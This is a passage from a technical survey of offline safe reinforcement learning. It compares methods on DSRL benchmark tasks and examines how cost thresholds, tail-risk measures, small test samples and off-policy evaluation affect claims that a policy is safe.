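Some earlier planners predict the cost of a half-finished, noisy plan and adjust the plan to reduce it. Chen and colleagues found that such predictions correlated poorly with the true cost in several DSRL tasks. SDGD instead gives the limit to the diffusion model as an input. At each step of noise removal, it computes one direction with the limit (s_l) and one without it (s_∅), and combines them:

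$$s_{\text{safe}}=(1+w)\,s_{l}-w\,s_{\varnothing} .$$

A positive w exaggerates the difference that the limit makes. SDGD then nudges the plan towards a higher predicted return.

That nudge can raise the cost, because high-return trajectories in the data are often costly. Before training the return predictor, Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the return of every trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, the ones the program would carry out before planning again. The penalty is large enough that even the best of these trajectories ranks below the worst one with no cost in those steps.

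One experiment swapped the roles of reward and cost in SDGD, so that reward was the input and a cost predictor provided the guidance. This version exceeded the cost limit in every task tested. In the Car robot's Button level 1 task, its normalized cost was 2.01, compared with 0.63 for SDGD.

Planning slows SDGD to about two decisions per second on a workstation graphics card, while FOCAL completes 1,000 steps of a simulated run in 1.43 seconds. The hardware differed, but not by enough to explain the gap.

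*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes O3SRL, which keeps the penalty on cost but changes how the algorithm sets it. An offline learner improves the policy under the current penalty, and a second procedure adjusts the penalty in response. "Online" refers to this repeated adjustment, since the method doesn't collect new data.

### The thresholds in use

The limits in these studies range from 5 to 80.

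| Study | Cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium | Cost limit in the other two simulators | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | Average over three limits |
| Brahmanage and Kumar (BCRL) | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | Average over three limits |
| Bai and colleagues (RCDT) | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | Average over three limits |
| Haroon and Fleming | 20 in Velocity tasks, 25 in others | Not tested | One limit per task |
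| Chen and colleagues (SDGD) | 10 | 10 | One limit |
| FOCAL | 10 | 5 | One limit per simulator |

The main results for O3SRL use a limit of 5.

FISOR's results show how much the cost limit alone can matter, because its training doesn't use the limit and the same policy can be scored at any limit. Chen and colleagues tested it at a limit of 10, so multiplying their normalized costs by 10 gives the episodic costs. The next table compares those costs with other limits.

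| Cost limit | Tasks within the limit (of 38) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 40 | 34 |
| 80 | 34 |

Depending on the threshold, the same FISOR behaviour would count as safe in 19 to 34 tasks. Averaging over three thresholds, as DSRL does, would give 33. The four tasks that are still unsafe at a threshold of 80 are Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks, in which FISOR's average cost was between 83 and 160.

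Methods that take the limit as an input can behave more cautiously when it is lowered, but they still stay within it on fewer tasks. The table below compares results under DSRL's three thresholds, taken from Brahmanage and Kumar or from Liu and colleagues, with Chen and colleagues' results at a threshold of 10. It also counts the tasks in which a method stayed within the limit and had a normalized reward of at least 0.5, the arbitrary cut-off used earlier.

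| Method | Within the limit, three thresholds | With reward of at least 0.5 | Within the limit, single limit of 10 | With reward of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 38 | 20 | – | – |
| SDGD | – | – | 36 | 8 |
| CAPS | 34 | 13 | 21 | 6 |
| FISOR (left half estimated) | 33 | 5 | 27 | 5 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | 7 | – | – |
| CCAC | 22 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| CDT | 21 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| LSPC (final policy) | 20 | 7 | – | – |
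| COptiDICE | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

CAPS drops from 34 tasks passed to 21, though some of that may come from differences between the two teams' training runs. CCAC loses only two tasks, but not because it adapts well. It still barely drives in MetaDrive, so it passes those nine tasks at either limit, and many of its failures have costs far above both limits. In the Car robot's Button level 1 task, for example, its cost was 33 times the limit of 10.

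Chen and colleagues' May 2026 tests are the most demanding of the comparisons that cover all 38 tasks. SDGD exceeded the limit only in the Point robot's Circle level 1 task and the drone's Circle task, and it had the highest reward of any safe method in roughly half the tasks. Its average reward over all tasks was 0.33, slightly below the 0.35 that FISOR and CAPS each averaged. In the three driving tasks with medium roads, SDGD's reward was 0.17 or 0.18, while FISOR also stayed within the limit and scored between 0.39 and 0.59.

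### Why the results do not form one ranking

The comparisons differ in their tasks as well as their limits, and this also affects how safe a method looks. FOCAL's 26 tasks leave out all eight Point robot tasks and the Car robot's four Push and Circle tasks. In Chen and colleagues' results, FISOR exceeded a limit of 10 in nine of those 12 omitted tasks but in only two of the other 26. FISOR's perfect record in the FOCAL comparison is therefore due in large part to which tasks were included, and FOCAL's own record might be too.

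The same method can count as safe in one comparison and unsafe in another, even at the same cost limit. On the Car robot's Goal level 1 task, FISOR's normalized cost is 0.83 in the FOCAL comparison and 1.31 in Chen and colleagues'. On the Walker2d task, the values are 0.97 and 1.10. Counting the tasks with a normalized cost below 1 turns such small differences into successes and failures.

Brahmanage and Kumar say they reran the baselines LSPC, CCAC and CAPS (CAPS because its paper gave no standard deviations) and copied the results for CDT and the older algorithms. Chen and colleagues do not say which of their baselines they reran.

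*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports that most of its baselines are based on OSRL's implementations. However, its rewards and costs for CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE in the Car robot's four Button and Goal tasks match those reported by Chen and colleagues to two decimal places. Separate training runs would almost certainly not agree on all 12 results, so both papers probably took them from an earlier paper.

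Many of the standard deviations in the FOCAL comparison also match those that Liu and colleagues published for other thresholds. For example, CPQ's cost in the Car robot's Button level 1 task is 40.06 ± 5.71 in the FOCAL comparison and 9.66 ± 5.71 in Liu and colleagues' results. A standard deviation from one experiment doesn't measure the spread in another, so these figures are not a reliable basis for judging whether FOCAL's advantage is larger than chance would produce.

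LSPC's original results come from training for a million steps, testing the policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps and reporting the best version. A user who has only logged data can't do this, so Brahmanage and Kumar trained LSPC for 100,000 or 200,000 steps, depending on the simulator, and scored the final policy. It was within the limit in 20 tasks, compared with 37 when they followed the original procedure. The two procedures differ in both training time and how the policy is selected, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

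These differences can outweigh the effect of the threshold. LSPC was within the limit in 15 of the 26 tasks in the FOCAL comparison, but in only 13 of the same 26 in Brahmanage and Kumar's final-policy test, although their limits were looser.

### Progress since 2024

Some of the improvement holds under DSRL's own thresholds. BCRL stayed within the cost limit with a reward of at least 0.5 in 20 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT, the best algorithm on this measure in Liu and colleagues' results. The gain is clearest in the MetaDrive driving tasks, where BCRL's average reward was 0.69 and BC-Safe's was 0.18, both with an average cost below the limit. At these thresholds, BCRL also stayed within the limit in all four of Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks, with rewards between 0.48 and 0.58, while BC-Safe exceeded it in two.

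Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on about two years of real ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The policy incurs a cost whenever its ship comes within 555 metres of another. They tested it in a simulation of the busiest recorded situations, in which the other ships follow their recorded paths without reacting. BCRL's ship was within 555 metres of another in 26% of time steps, compared with 30% for the human captains, and it reached its destination in 88% of runs. CCAC would rank best on cost alone, at 11% of time steps, but it never reached the destination.

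At a cost limit of 10, high reward is still rare. SDGD's reward was at least 0.5 in only eight of the 36 tasks where it stayed within the limit, and below 0.1 in another eight. The Circle tasks also remain difficult. At level 1, SDGD's cost with the Point robot was 2.74 times the limit, and its reward with the Car robot was only 0.14.

The Push tasks have low rewards for a different reason. In Brahmanage and Kumar's tables, no method scores above 0.33 on any of the four tasks, even methods that ignore the cost limit in practice. Pushing the box to the goal seems hard to learn from these data even without a cost constraint.

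The cost limit keeps rewards low in the Button tasks. CPQ scored up to 0.69, but with at least three times the permitted cost. In Brahmanage and Kumar's main comparison, no policy within the limit scored above 0.12 in any Button task, and BCRL's average return in the two tasks with the Car robot was below the lowest return in the data. Even when they trained BCRL for longer and used the simulator to pick its best version, its highest reward in a Button task was 0.23. SDGD's rewards in the four tasks were between −0.05 and 0.05. FOCAL, tested only on the two Car tasks, scored −0.01 and 0.00. These low-scoring policies all count as safe, but they probably press few correct buttons.

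## What an average cost below the threshold says about deployment risk

Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 test episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost per episode is 10. With a cost threshold of 25, its normalized cost is 0.4, which counts as safe, even though one episode in ten incurs four times the permitted cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to argue that an average alone doesn't describe a policy's worst episodes. This problem arises even with a single threshold, and averaging over several thresholds can also hide an exceeded limit.

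### Exceedance rate and CVaR

The *exceedance rate* is the probability that an episode costs more than the threshold κ:

$$p=\Pr\left[C(\tau)>\kappa\right].$$

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst given fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, the CVaR is the average of the ten highest costs. In the example, the exceedance rate is 10% and the CVaR is 100. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is within the threshold, so this policy fails their test.

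The average does put some limit on both measures, because costs are never negative:

$$p\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\kappa},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

A normalized cost of 0.4 therefore guarantees that no more than 40% of episodes exceed the threshold. If the average cost is 10, the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of at most 100, which is exactly their average in the example. The average cost alone proves that a policy is tail-safe only if the normalized cost is 0.1 or less.

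The exceedance rate and CVaR can rank policies differently. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in the Point robot's Goal level 1 task and trained one policy for each number, using a threshold of 25.

| Hazards | Average return | Episodes within the threshold | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
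| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The policy for two hazards had the fewest episodes over the threshold, but its CVaR was higher than the four-hazard policy's. The two-hazard policy's ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162. Four of them were within the threshold, so the other six must have averaged at least 177. Each row comes from a single training run, so the table doesn't establish how the number of hazards affects risk.

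The exceedance rate has the opposite weakness to CVaR's, because it ignores the size of a violation. Haroon and Fleming point out that an episode with a cost of 26 counts as fully unsafe when the limit is 25. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) therefore reports both the exceedance rate and the average excess among episodes that break the limit, which would be 75 in the opening example. Its figures cover training episodes, so they measure the risk of learning online, not the risk of using the finished policy.

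### Worst episodes in navigation and locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks: both levels of the Point robot's Goal task and level 1 of its Button task. The algorithms were CPO, FOCOPS and the Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC, all of which are also in FSRL, the library that generated DSRL's data. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes. In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the threshold of 25.

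Those figures overstate how much risk the average hides. Not every algorithm ran on every task. In eight of the nine combinations, the average cost was above 25, so the policies would also have failed the usual test. The exception was CPO on the Goal level 1 task, with an average cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139.

A more extreme case came from OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming built to penalise predicted tail cost. On the Point robot's Push task, its average cost was 20 and its CVaR, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, was 204. That is about ten times the average, which is the most it can be, so nearly all of the cost must have come from the worst tenth.

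The next table lists every result in their two main comparisons whose average cost is within the threshold. The figures are averages over training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal level 1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Point, Push level 1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| Point, Push level 1 | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| HalfCheetah, Velocity | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
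| Hopper, Velocity | OQ-SAC | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Hopper, Velocity | PPO-Lag | 517 | 7.5 | 18 |
| Ant, Velocity | OQ-SAC | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ant, Velocity | SAC-Lag | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Ant, Velocity | PPO-Lag | 171 | 4.1 | 15 |
| Walker2d, Velocity | OQ-SAC | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Walker2d, Velocity | SAC-Lag | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In the Velocity tasks, all eight results with an average cost within the threshold also had a CVaR within it, although a few individual training runs did not. The three navigation results with an average cost within the threshold all had a CVaR above it. Those navigation policies also had very low returns, so they were dangerous in some episodes and achieved little in the rest.

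Stricter constraints did not solve the problem in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches on the Goal level 1 task:

- training a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead
- giving the policy its remaining cost budget as an input
- raising the penalty in response to the worst recent episodes
- training a critic to predict the whole distribution of future cost

None of the 17 policies measured, including one trained without a constraint, had a CVaR of 25 or below. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

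In locomotion, simpler methods that targeted only average cost were enough to produce tail-safe policies. With an average-cost target of 10 instead of 25, the Lagrangian version of SAC produced a HalfCheetah policy with a CVaR of 0 and a return of 1,693, though in only one training run. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost instead of tail cost was also tail-safe in both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested it. Tail safety seems to have depended more on the task than on whether the algorithm targeted average or tail cost.

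Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that a policy can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A simulated runner can do so by staying just under the speed limit. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either had little return or were too rare. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from other differences between the two groups of tasks, because every task in which the policy controlled its worst episodes was a locomotion task.

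All these policies learned online in one of DSRL's simulators. The results show that a policy can pass a test of average cost in that simulator and still have episodes with very high cost, but they don't show how often offline algorithms produce such policies.

### Episodes over the limit after training on DSRL data

Haroon and Fleming give more direct evidence by also counting the test episodes that exceeded the limit for the policies in their 15-task comparison. Pooled over the 15 tasks, at most 62.7% of episodes exceeded the limit when the policy copied every trajectory (BC-All), 24.3% when it copied only the safe ones (BC-Safe) and 22.4% when it copied those that Haroon and Fleming's own filter selected.

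These figures are upper confidence limits at 90% confidence, not the observed shares. The observed shares must be within about two percentage points of the limits because the pools are large, with 1,500 episodes for BC-All and 7,500 for each of the others.

The table gives the upper confidence limit on the exceedance rate for seven of the 12 tasks in which BC-Safe's average cost was within the limit.

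| Task | Cost limit | BC-Safe's average cost | Normalized cost | Exceedance rate, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle level 1 | 25 | 4.7 | 0.19 | 8.5% |
| Ant, Velocity | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 5.6% |
| Car, Goal level 1 | 25 | 9.0 | 0.36 | 14.7% |
| Point, Goal level 1 | 25 | 12.6 | 0.50 | 22.1% |
| Point, Goal level 2 | 25 | 21.4 | 0.85 | 35.0% |
| Car, Button level 1 | 25 | 22.3 | 0.89 | 27.2% |
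| Hopper, Velocity | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 24.6% |

In the Point robot's Goal level 1 task, the average cost was half the limit, but about one episode in five exceeded the limit. At level 2, where the policy also counts as safe, about one in three did. The average is still informative, since the tasks with the lowest averages also had few episodes over the limit. But it is a poor guide near the limit. The Hopper had a higher normalized cost than the Point robot at Goal level 2, yet a clearly smaller share of its episodes went over.

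BC-Safe's pooled figure of 24.3% includes the three tasks where it failed the average test. Across the 12 tasks where it passed, the upper limits average 19%.

Each figure for BC-Safe also averages five training runs, so it describes a policy picked at random from the five. An operator would deploy only one, and the runs can differ widely. Haroon and Fleming ran the policies trained on their own selection for another 2,000 episodes each. In the Point robot's Circle level 1 task, three runs had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, and the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1. The average over all five was 21, within the limit of 25, although two of the policies exceeded that limit.

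The two unsafe policies also failed in different ways. The worse one had a median episode cost of 54, so it routinely exceeded the limit. The other had a median of 14, but a minority of high-cost episodes pushed its average over the limit.

### How little 20 episodes can establish

DSRL's standard evaluation runs each policy for 20 episodes. If the true exceedance rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance that none of n episodes exceeds the threshold is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

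$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 episodes, the upper limit is 13.9%, so a policy that exceeds the threshold in about one episode out of seven could still have a perfect test record. The next table gives the upper limit for larger tests, and for tests in which one episode exceeds the threshold. It uses the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method, which Haroon and Fleming also use.

| Test episodes | Upper limit if none exceeds the threshold | Upper limit if one does |
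|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The policy from the opening example has a 12% chance of completing 20 episodes without any cost. It would almost always pass the average-cost test, because its average over 20 episodes exceeds 25 only if at least six of them are high-cost, which has a probability of about 1%.

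DSRL's protocol has a total of 60 episodes across three training runs at each threshold. The corresponding limit of 4.9% again applies to a policy picked at random from the three. Adding the episodes from the other two thresholds doesn't help, because an algorithm may behave differently when the threshold changes. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the same episodes to choose the policy or its settings.

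Estimating CVaR takes even more data because it depends only on the worst episodes. The worst 10% of 20 episodes is two episodes, and Tetteh and Fleming's own estimates are each based on ten. A test with no exceedances also doesn't show how far over the limit the first one would be. At an exceedance rate of 4.9%, a delivery robot that makes 200 trips a day would exceed the limit on about ten of them, and each could be slightly or far over.

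Simulated episodes take little compute compared with training, so researchers could run many more of them. Haroon and Fleming's larger test, with 2,000 episodes per policy, didn't change which of the 15 tasks passed the average test, which suggests that 100 episodes per run had been enough for that purpose. The reason to run more is to detect rare severe episodes.

### What the cost labels leave out

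CVaR and the exceedance rate still depend on how cost is defined, and in most DSRL tasks the cost ignores severity. A car that drives slightly too fast for 30 steps has a cost of 30, while a car that hits another vehicle at high speed and bounces clear within one step can have a cost of 1. The first drive would count as more dangerous under both measures.

A graded cost would help, but it can be hard to define. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) constrains a robot's velocity directly, so exceeding the limit by a wide margin counts for more than exceeding it slightly. For navigation, the same paper uses a cost of 0 or 1 because there is no comparable quantity to measure. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that a continuous measure of violation is often unavailable in practice.

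The average cost also doesn't show how a policy would perform under conditions that differ from the test. OSRL evaluates a policy in the simulator that produced its training data, with the same distribution of layouts and traffic. Suppose the high-cost tenth of episodes in the opening example are those that start close to a hazard. If such starts are three times as common where the robot is used, the average cost rises from 10 to 30, above the threshold of 25.

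Sensor errors can have a similar effect. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that the optimal policies for many constrained problems become unsafe when an attacker makes carefully designed changes to their observations. One effective attack, which chose changes to maximise reward, caused violations while keeping the return high, so an operator who monitored only the return would not notice. DSRL has no standard test for this kind of attack.

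Deliberate attacks are a worst case, but ordinary changes also matter. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tests algorithms designed for robustness under 44 kinds and degrees of disturbance, covering observations, actions, delays and the simulator's physics. Changes to the physics did the most damage in the two tasks that combined several disturbances. Most of the offline algorithms were barely more robust than the standard versions they extend, possibly because they must stay close to a fixed dataset.

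### When an average is the right limit

A CMDP limits expected cost, so an algorithm that meets the limit has done what the designer asked. This limit also suits harm that adds up over many episodes, such as wear on a joint or a machine's exposure to radiation. Over 1,000 episodes, the policy from the opening example has an expected total cost of 10,000, and the actual total will almost certainly be between 7,000 and 13,000. A policy that has a cost of exactly 10 in every episode also reaches 10,000. If the joint can withstand a total cost of 25,000 before its next service, both policies are acceptable.

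This argument requires that harm accumulates evenly. If a cost of 100 in one episode breaks the joint, the total over 1,000 episodes is irrelevant. The argument also fails if different people bear the cost of different episodes, because other people's safe trips don't help a passenger in a crash.

The average also has practical advantages. It uses every test episode, so it needs fewer of them than CVaR for a stable estimate. It is also easier to learn, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This lets a cost critic build its prediction one step at a time, which CVaR doesn't allow in the same way. Finally, papers commonly report the average, which makes it useful for comparing methods. Even *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which is about safety in individual states, reports average cost so that readers can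 compare FOCAL with earlier methods.

A designer who cares about individual episodes could still constrain the average cost but set a lower threshold. The inequality given earlier guarantees that if the average cost is 2.5, no more than 10% of episodes have a cost above 25. Tetteh and Fleming's experiments suggest that a lower threshold can work in locomotion, but that in navigation the policy may stop performing the task before its worst episodes become acceptable.

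### Offline methods with stricter limits

Some offline methods do aim for more than a low average. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, require every trajectory to stay within the budget b:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\tau)\le b\ \text{ for every trajectory }\tau .$$

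The TREBI method uses a diffusion model to plan a stretch of behaviour. If the plan's predicted cost is within the remaining budget, TREBI adjusts the plan only to raise its reward. If the predicted cost is too high, it also adjusts the plan to reduce the cost. After each action, it subtracts the action's cost from the budget and later plans again.

In theory, TREBI's trajectories stay within the budget except for an error term:

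$$C(\tau)\le b+\sum_{t=0}^{L}\frac{\gamma^{t}\,K}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}} .$$

Here L is the last step, K is a constant that depends on the cost function and the chosen confidence level, and N(s, a) is how many times the data contain action a in state s. A state-action pair that appears 100 times adds a tenth as much error as one that appears once. In robot tasks with continuous measurements, exact repeats are rare, so the error term could be large.

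Lin and colleagues show the spread of costs across episodes as well as the mean. They also tested TREBI on a live advertising platform, where a program bids for advertising slots on behalf of businesses. Each advertiser sets a minimum return on its spending, and the program violates the constraint if it fails to reach that minimum. The training data covered about 1.9 billion recorded bids from one month. In a ten-day test with 29,660 advertisers, TREBI violated the constraint in 14.7% of trajectories. The four other offline methods had violation rates between 18.7% and 22.9%, with CPQ at 20.8% and BCQ-Lag at 22.9%.

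This is rare evidence from real use, and the method designed to satisfy the constraint every time still violated it about one time in seven. The comparison also puts CPQ and BCQ-Lag at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues trained them for a single average budget when actual budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. Retraining them for each advertiser was impractical.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) sets the limit on expected cost to zero. An average of zero leaves no room for any violation, so a policy that meets this limit on average also meets it in each episode. The paper's method, MoViL, begins with all states that have no cost. In each round it keeps mainly the states from which recorded actions lead safely to another state in the set, so after k rounds the remaining states should allow at least k more safe steps. After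 training, MoViL checks each proposed action against what it has learned and looks for an alternative if the action fails the check.

Wang and Zhang's guarantee for learning these sets from data assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, which isn't true in random traffic. They report that MoViL met the average cost limit on all 17 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. These results are strong evidence of low cost, but they don't show that MoViL avoids all violations, which is its aim. Tayal and colleagues likewise train EpiFlow without a cost limit and apply a limit of 10 only when they report normalized costs.

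The upper bound on average cost in *COptiDICE* guards against underestimating the average. It doesn't control the tail of the cost distribution, because even a perfectly known average can come from a few very high-cost episodes.

Most methods that constrain CVaR itself are for online learning. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a distribution of future cost for each action and limits the average of its upper tail. This limit applies to discounted cost, so it does not directly constrain the CVaR of episodic cost.

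Applying this approach to DSRL could produce inaccurate CVaR estimates, because they depend on how often an action leads to a bad outcome, and the density filter may have changed those frequencies. If it did, a critic trained on the filtered data would learn the wrong probabilities, even with unlimited training.

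## Choosing and certifying a policy without a simulator

Liu and colleagues tuned the algorithms in their benchmark by running policies in the simulator, because they wanted to show each algorithm at its best. They say that tuning without a simulator is an open research problem outside the scope of their paper. An operator who has only a log must choose an algorithm, its settings and a final policy without any test runs.

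### What simulator access adds to the scores

The tuning had three steps:

1. Liu and colleagues started from the default settings of Tianshou, a reinforcement learning library. They removed the cost limit and adjusted general settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the networks, until the agent could complete the task.
2. They set a cost threshold of 40 and tried a grid of values for the safety settings, such as the strength of the penalty on cost. They kept the combination with the best overall performance.
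3. They searched a second grid for settings specific to one algorithm, such as the number of attention heads in CDT's transformer.

The published scores therefore estimate how well an algorithm performs once someone has found good settings for it, which may differ from what an operator would get on a first attempt with a new log. The difference is probably larger for algorithms with many settings. BC-Safe has no cost penalty to tune, so it gains little from tuning, while BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag depend on it.

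CDT also needs a target return for each task. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CAPS, points out that CDT's designers set these targets by hand and did not explain how they chose them.

A few test episodes in a simulator will often reveal that poor settings have made a policy unsafe. Without a simulator, the operator has to use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the cost of each candidate policy from episodes that other policies produced.

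### Reweighting the recorded trajectories

Importance weighting counts each recorded trajectory more or less heavily, depending on how likely the new policy would be to produce it. For n trajectories of T steps, the estimated cost is

$$\hat C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,C(\tau_i),\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t^{i}\mid s_t^{i})}{\pi_\beta(a_t^{i}\mid s_t^{i})} .$$

Here π is the new policy and π_β is the behaviour policy. If the new policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take the recorded actions, the trajectory gets twice the weight. The estimate is correct on average if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take, but a single estimate can be far from the true value.

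In this invented example, every drive has three places where the car can overtake. The recorded drivers overtook with probability 0.1 at each place, and the new policy does so with probability 0.5. A drive with three overtakes has a cost of 160, and any other drive has a cost of 0. The new policy makes all three overtakes in 12.5% of drives, so its true average cost is 20, twice the threshold of 10.

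In the log, only one drive in 1,000 has three overtakes, and each such drive has a weight of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The table shows what an operator with 100 recorded drives would conclude.

| Drives with three overtakes in the log | Probability | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0 |
| One | 9.1% | 200 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 400 or more |

The estimates average 20, but none of them is close to 20. Nine times out of ten, the estimated cost is zero, even though the policy's true cost is twice the permitted limit. If the recorded drivers had never overtaken, the estimate would always be zero.

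Longer episodes make this worse, because the weight is a product with one factor per step. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average weight is 1 for any episode length, but the average squared weight over T steps is 1.04 to the power T, which is about 50 for 100 steps and about 10¹⁷ for 1,000 steps, the length of many DSRL episodes. At 1,000 steps, almost all the weight would belong to trajectories too rare to appear in any log.

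*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some assumptions, the variance must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Doubly robust estimators reduce the variance by combining the weights with a learned model of the environment. But *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) says that over long episodes these estimators either keep a high variance or rely entirely on the model, which may be biased.

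DSRL's records lack the behaviour policies' action probabilities, so a user would also have to estimate the denominator of every factor. Small errors in 1,000 factors can multiply into a large error.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue proposed an alternative that needs no action probabilities. Fitted Q evaluation, which they introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), trains a function to predict the policy's future cost. It starts with an arbitrary function Q₀ and repeatedly solves

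$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-\big[c_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',\pi(s_i'))\big]\Big)^2 .$$

Each round fits the function to the recorded cost c of a step plus the previous round's prediction for the next state s′ and the action the new policy would take there. After the last round, the average prediction over starting states is the estimated discounted cost.

BCQ-Lag's cost critic uses the same training target, but here the policy stays fixed during training. This makes the estimate more stable, though still prone to extrapolation error if the data lack the action π(s′).

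Le and colleagues prove a bound on the error. After enough rounds, it is approximately

$$\left|C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\,\sqrt{\beta}\,\left(2d+\epsilon\right).$$

Here d is the error that remains because the function can't represent the target exactly, and ε shrinks with more data. β measures how much more often some sequence of policies could reach a state and action than that pair appears in the data. If the data lack an action that a policy could take, β can be infinite, and the bound then provides no guarantee.

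The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 995, so even if d is 0, β is 1 and ε is only 0.001, the permitted error is about 1. That is half the discounted limit corresponding to a threshold of 20 over 1,000 steps. With β = 100, the permitted error is about 10.

Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound. In each of two tasks, Le and colleagues estimated the constraint cost of a single policy using their method, fitted Q evaluation, and three estimators that use importance weights. On an 8-by-8 grid with holes to avoid, fitted Q evaluation was about as accurate as the best alternatives. In a car-racing game with camera images and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it was far more accurate than all three.

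*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that methods for predicting value directly also do worse as the new policy departs further from the behaviour policy.

Le and colleagues also used these cost estimates during training, raising the penalty whenever the estimated cost exceeded the limit. O3SRL, from *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also adjusts a penalty repeatedly, but its practical version does so without off-policy evaluation. Omitting that evaluation removes one source of error from training, but the operator still needs a way to check the finished policy.

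### How well the estimates choose policies

To choose between policies by return, an operator only needs to rank them correctly. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested whether fitted Q evaluation could do this in *NeoRL*, a benchmark designed to resemble real logs more closely. They trained several offline algorithms with various settings on nine datasets for the Walker2d robot, and saved hundreds of policies per dataset. They ranked the policies from the second half of training by estimated return and compared this with the ranking by true return.

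The average rank correlation was −0.005, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what random guessing would give. On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, the top-ranked policy scored 0.091 on average, while a policy picked at random scored 0.430. Even the best of the five top-ranked policies averaged 0.334.

The top-ranked policy was worse than a random pick on all nine datasets, which a lack of correlation alone would not explain. The method probably gave its highest estimates to policies whose value it greatly overestimated, much as an offline learner favours actions whose value it overestimates. Qin and colleagues recommend evaluating policies on recorded data not used in training. The experiment covers only return, for one robot and one estimator. Checking policies against a cost limit is harder, because a correct ranking by cost isn't enough to identify which policies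 are below the limit.

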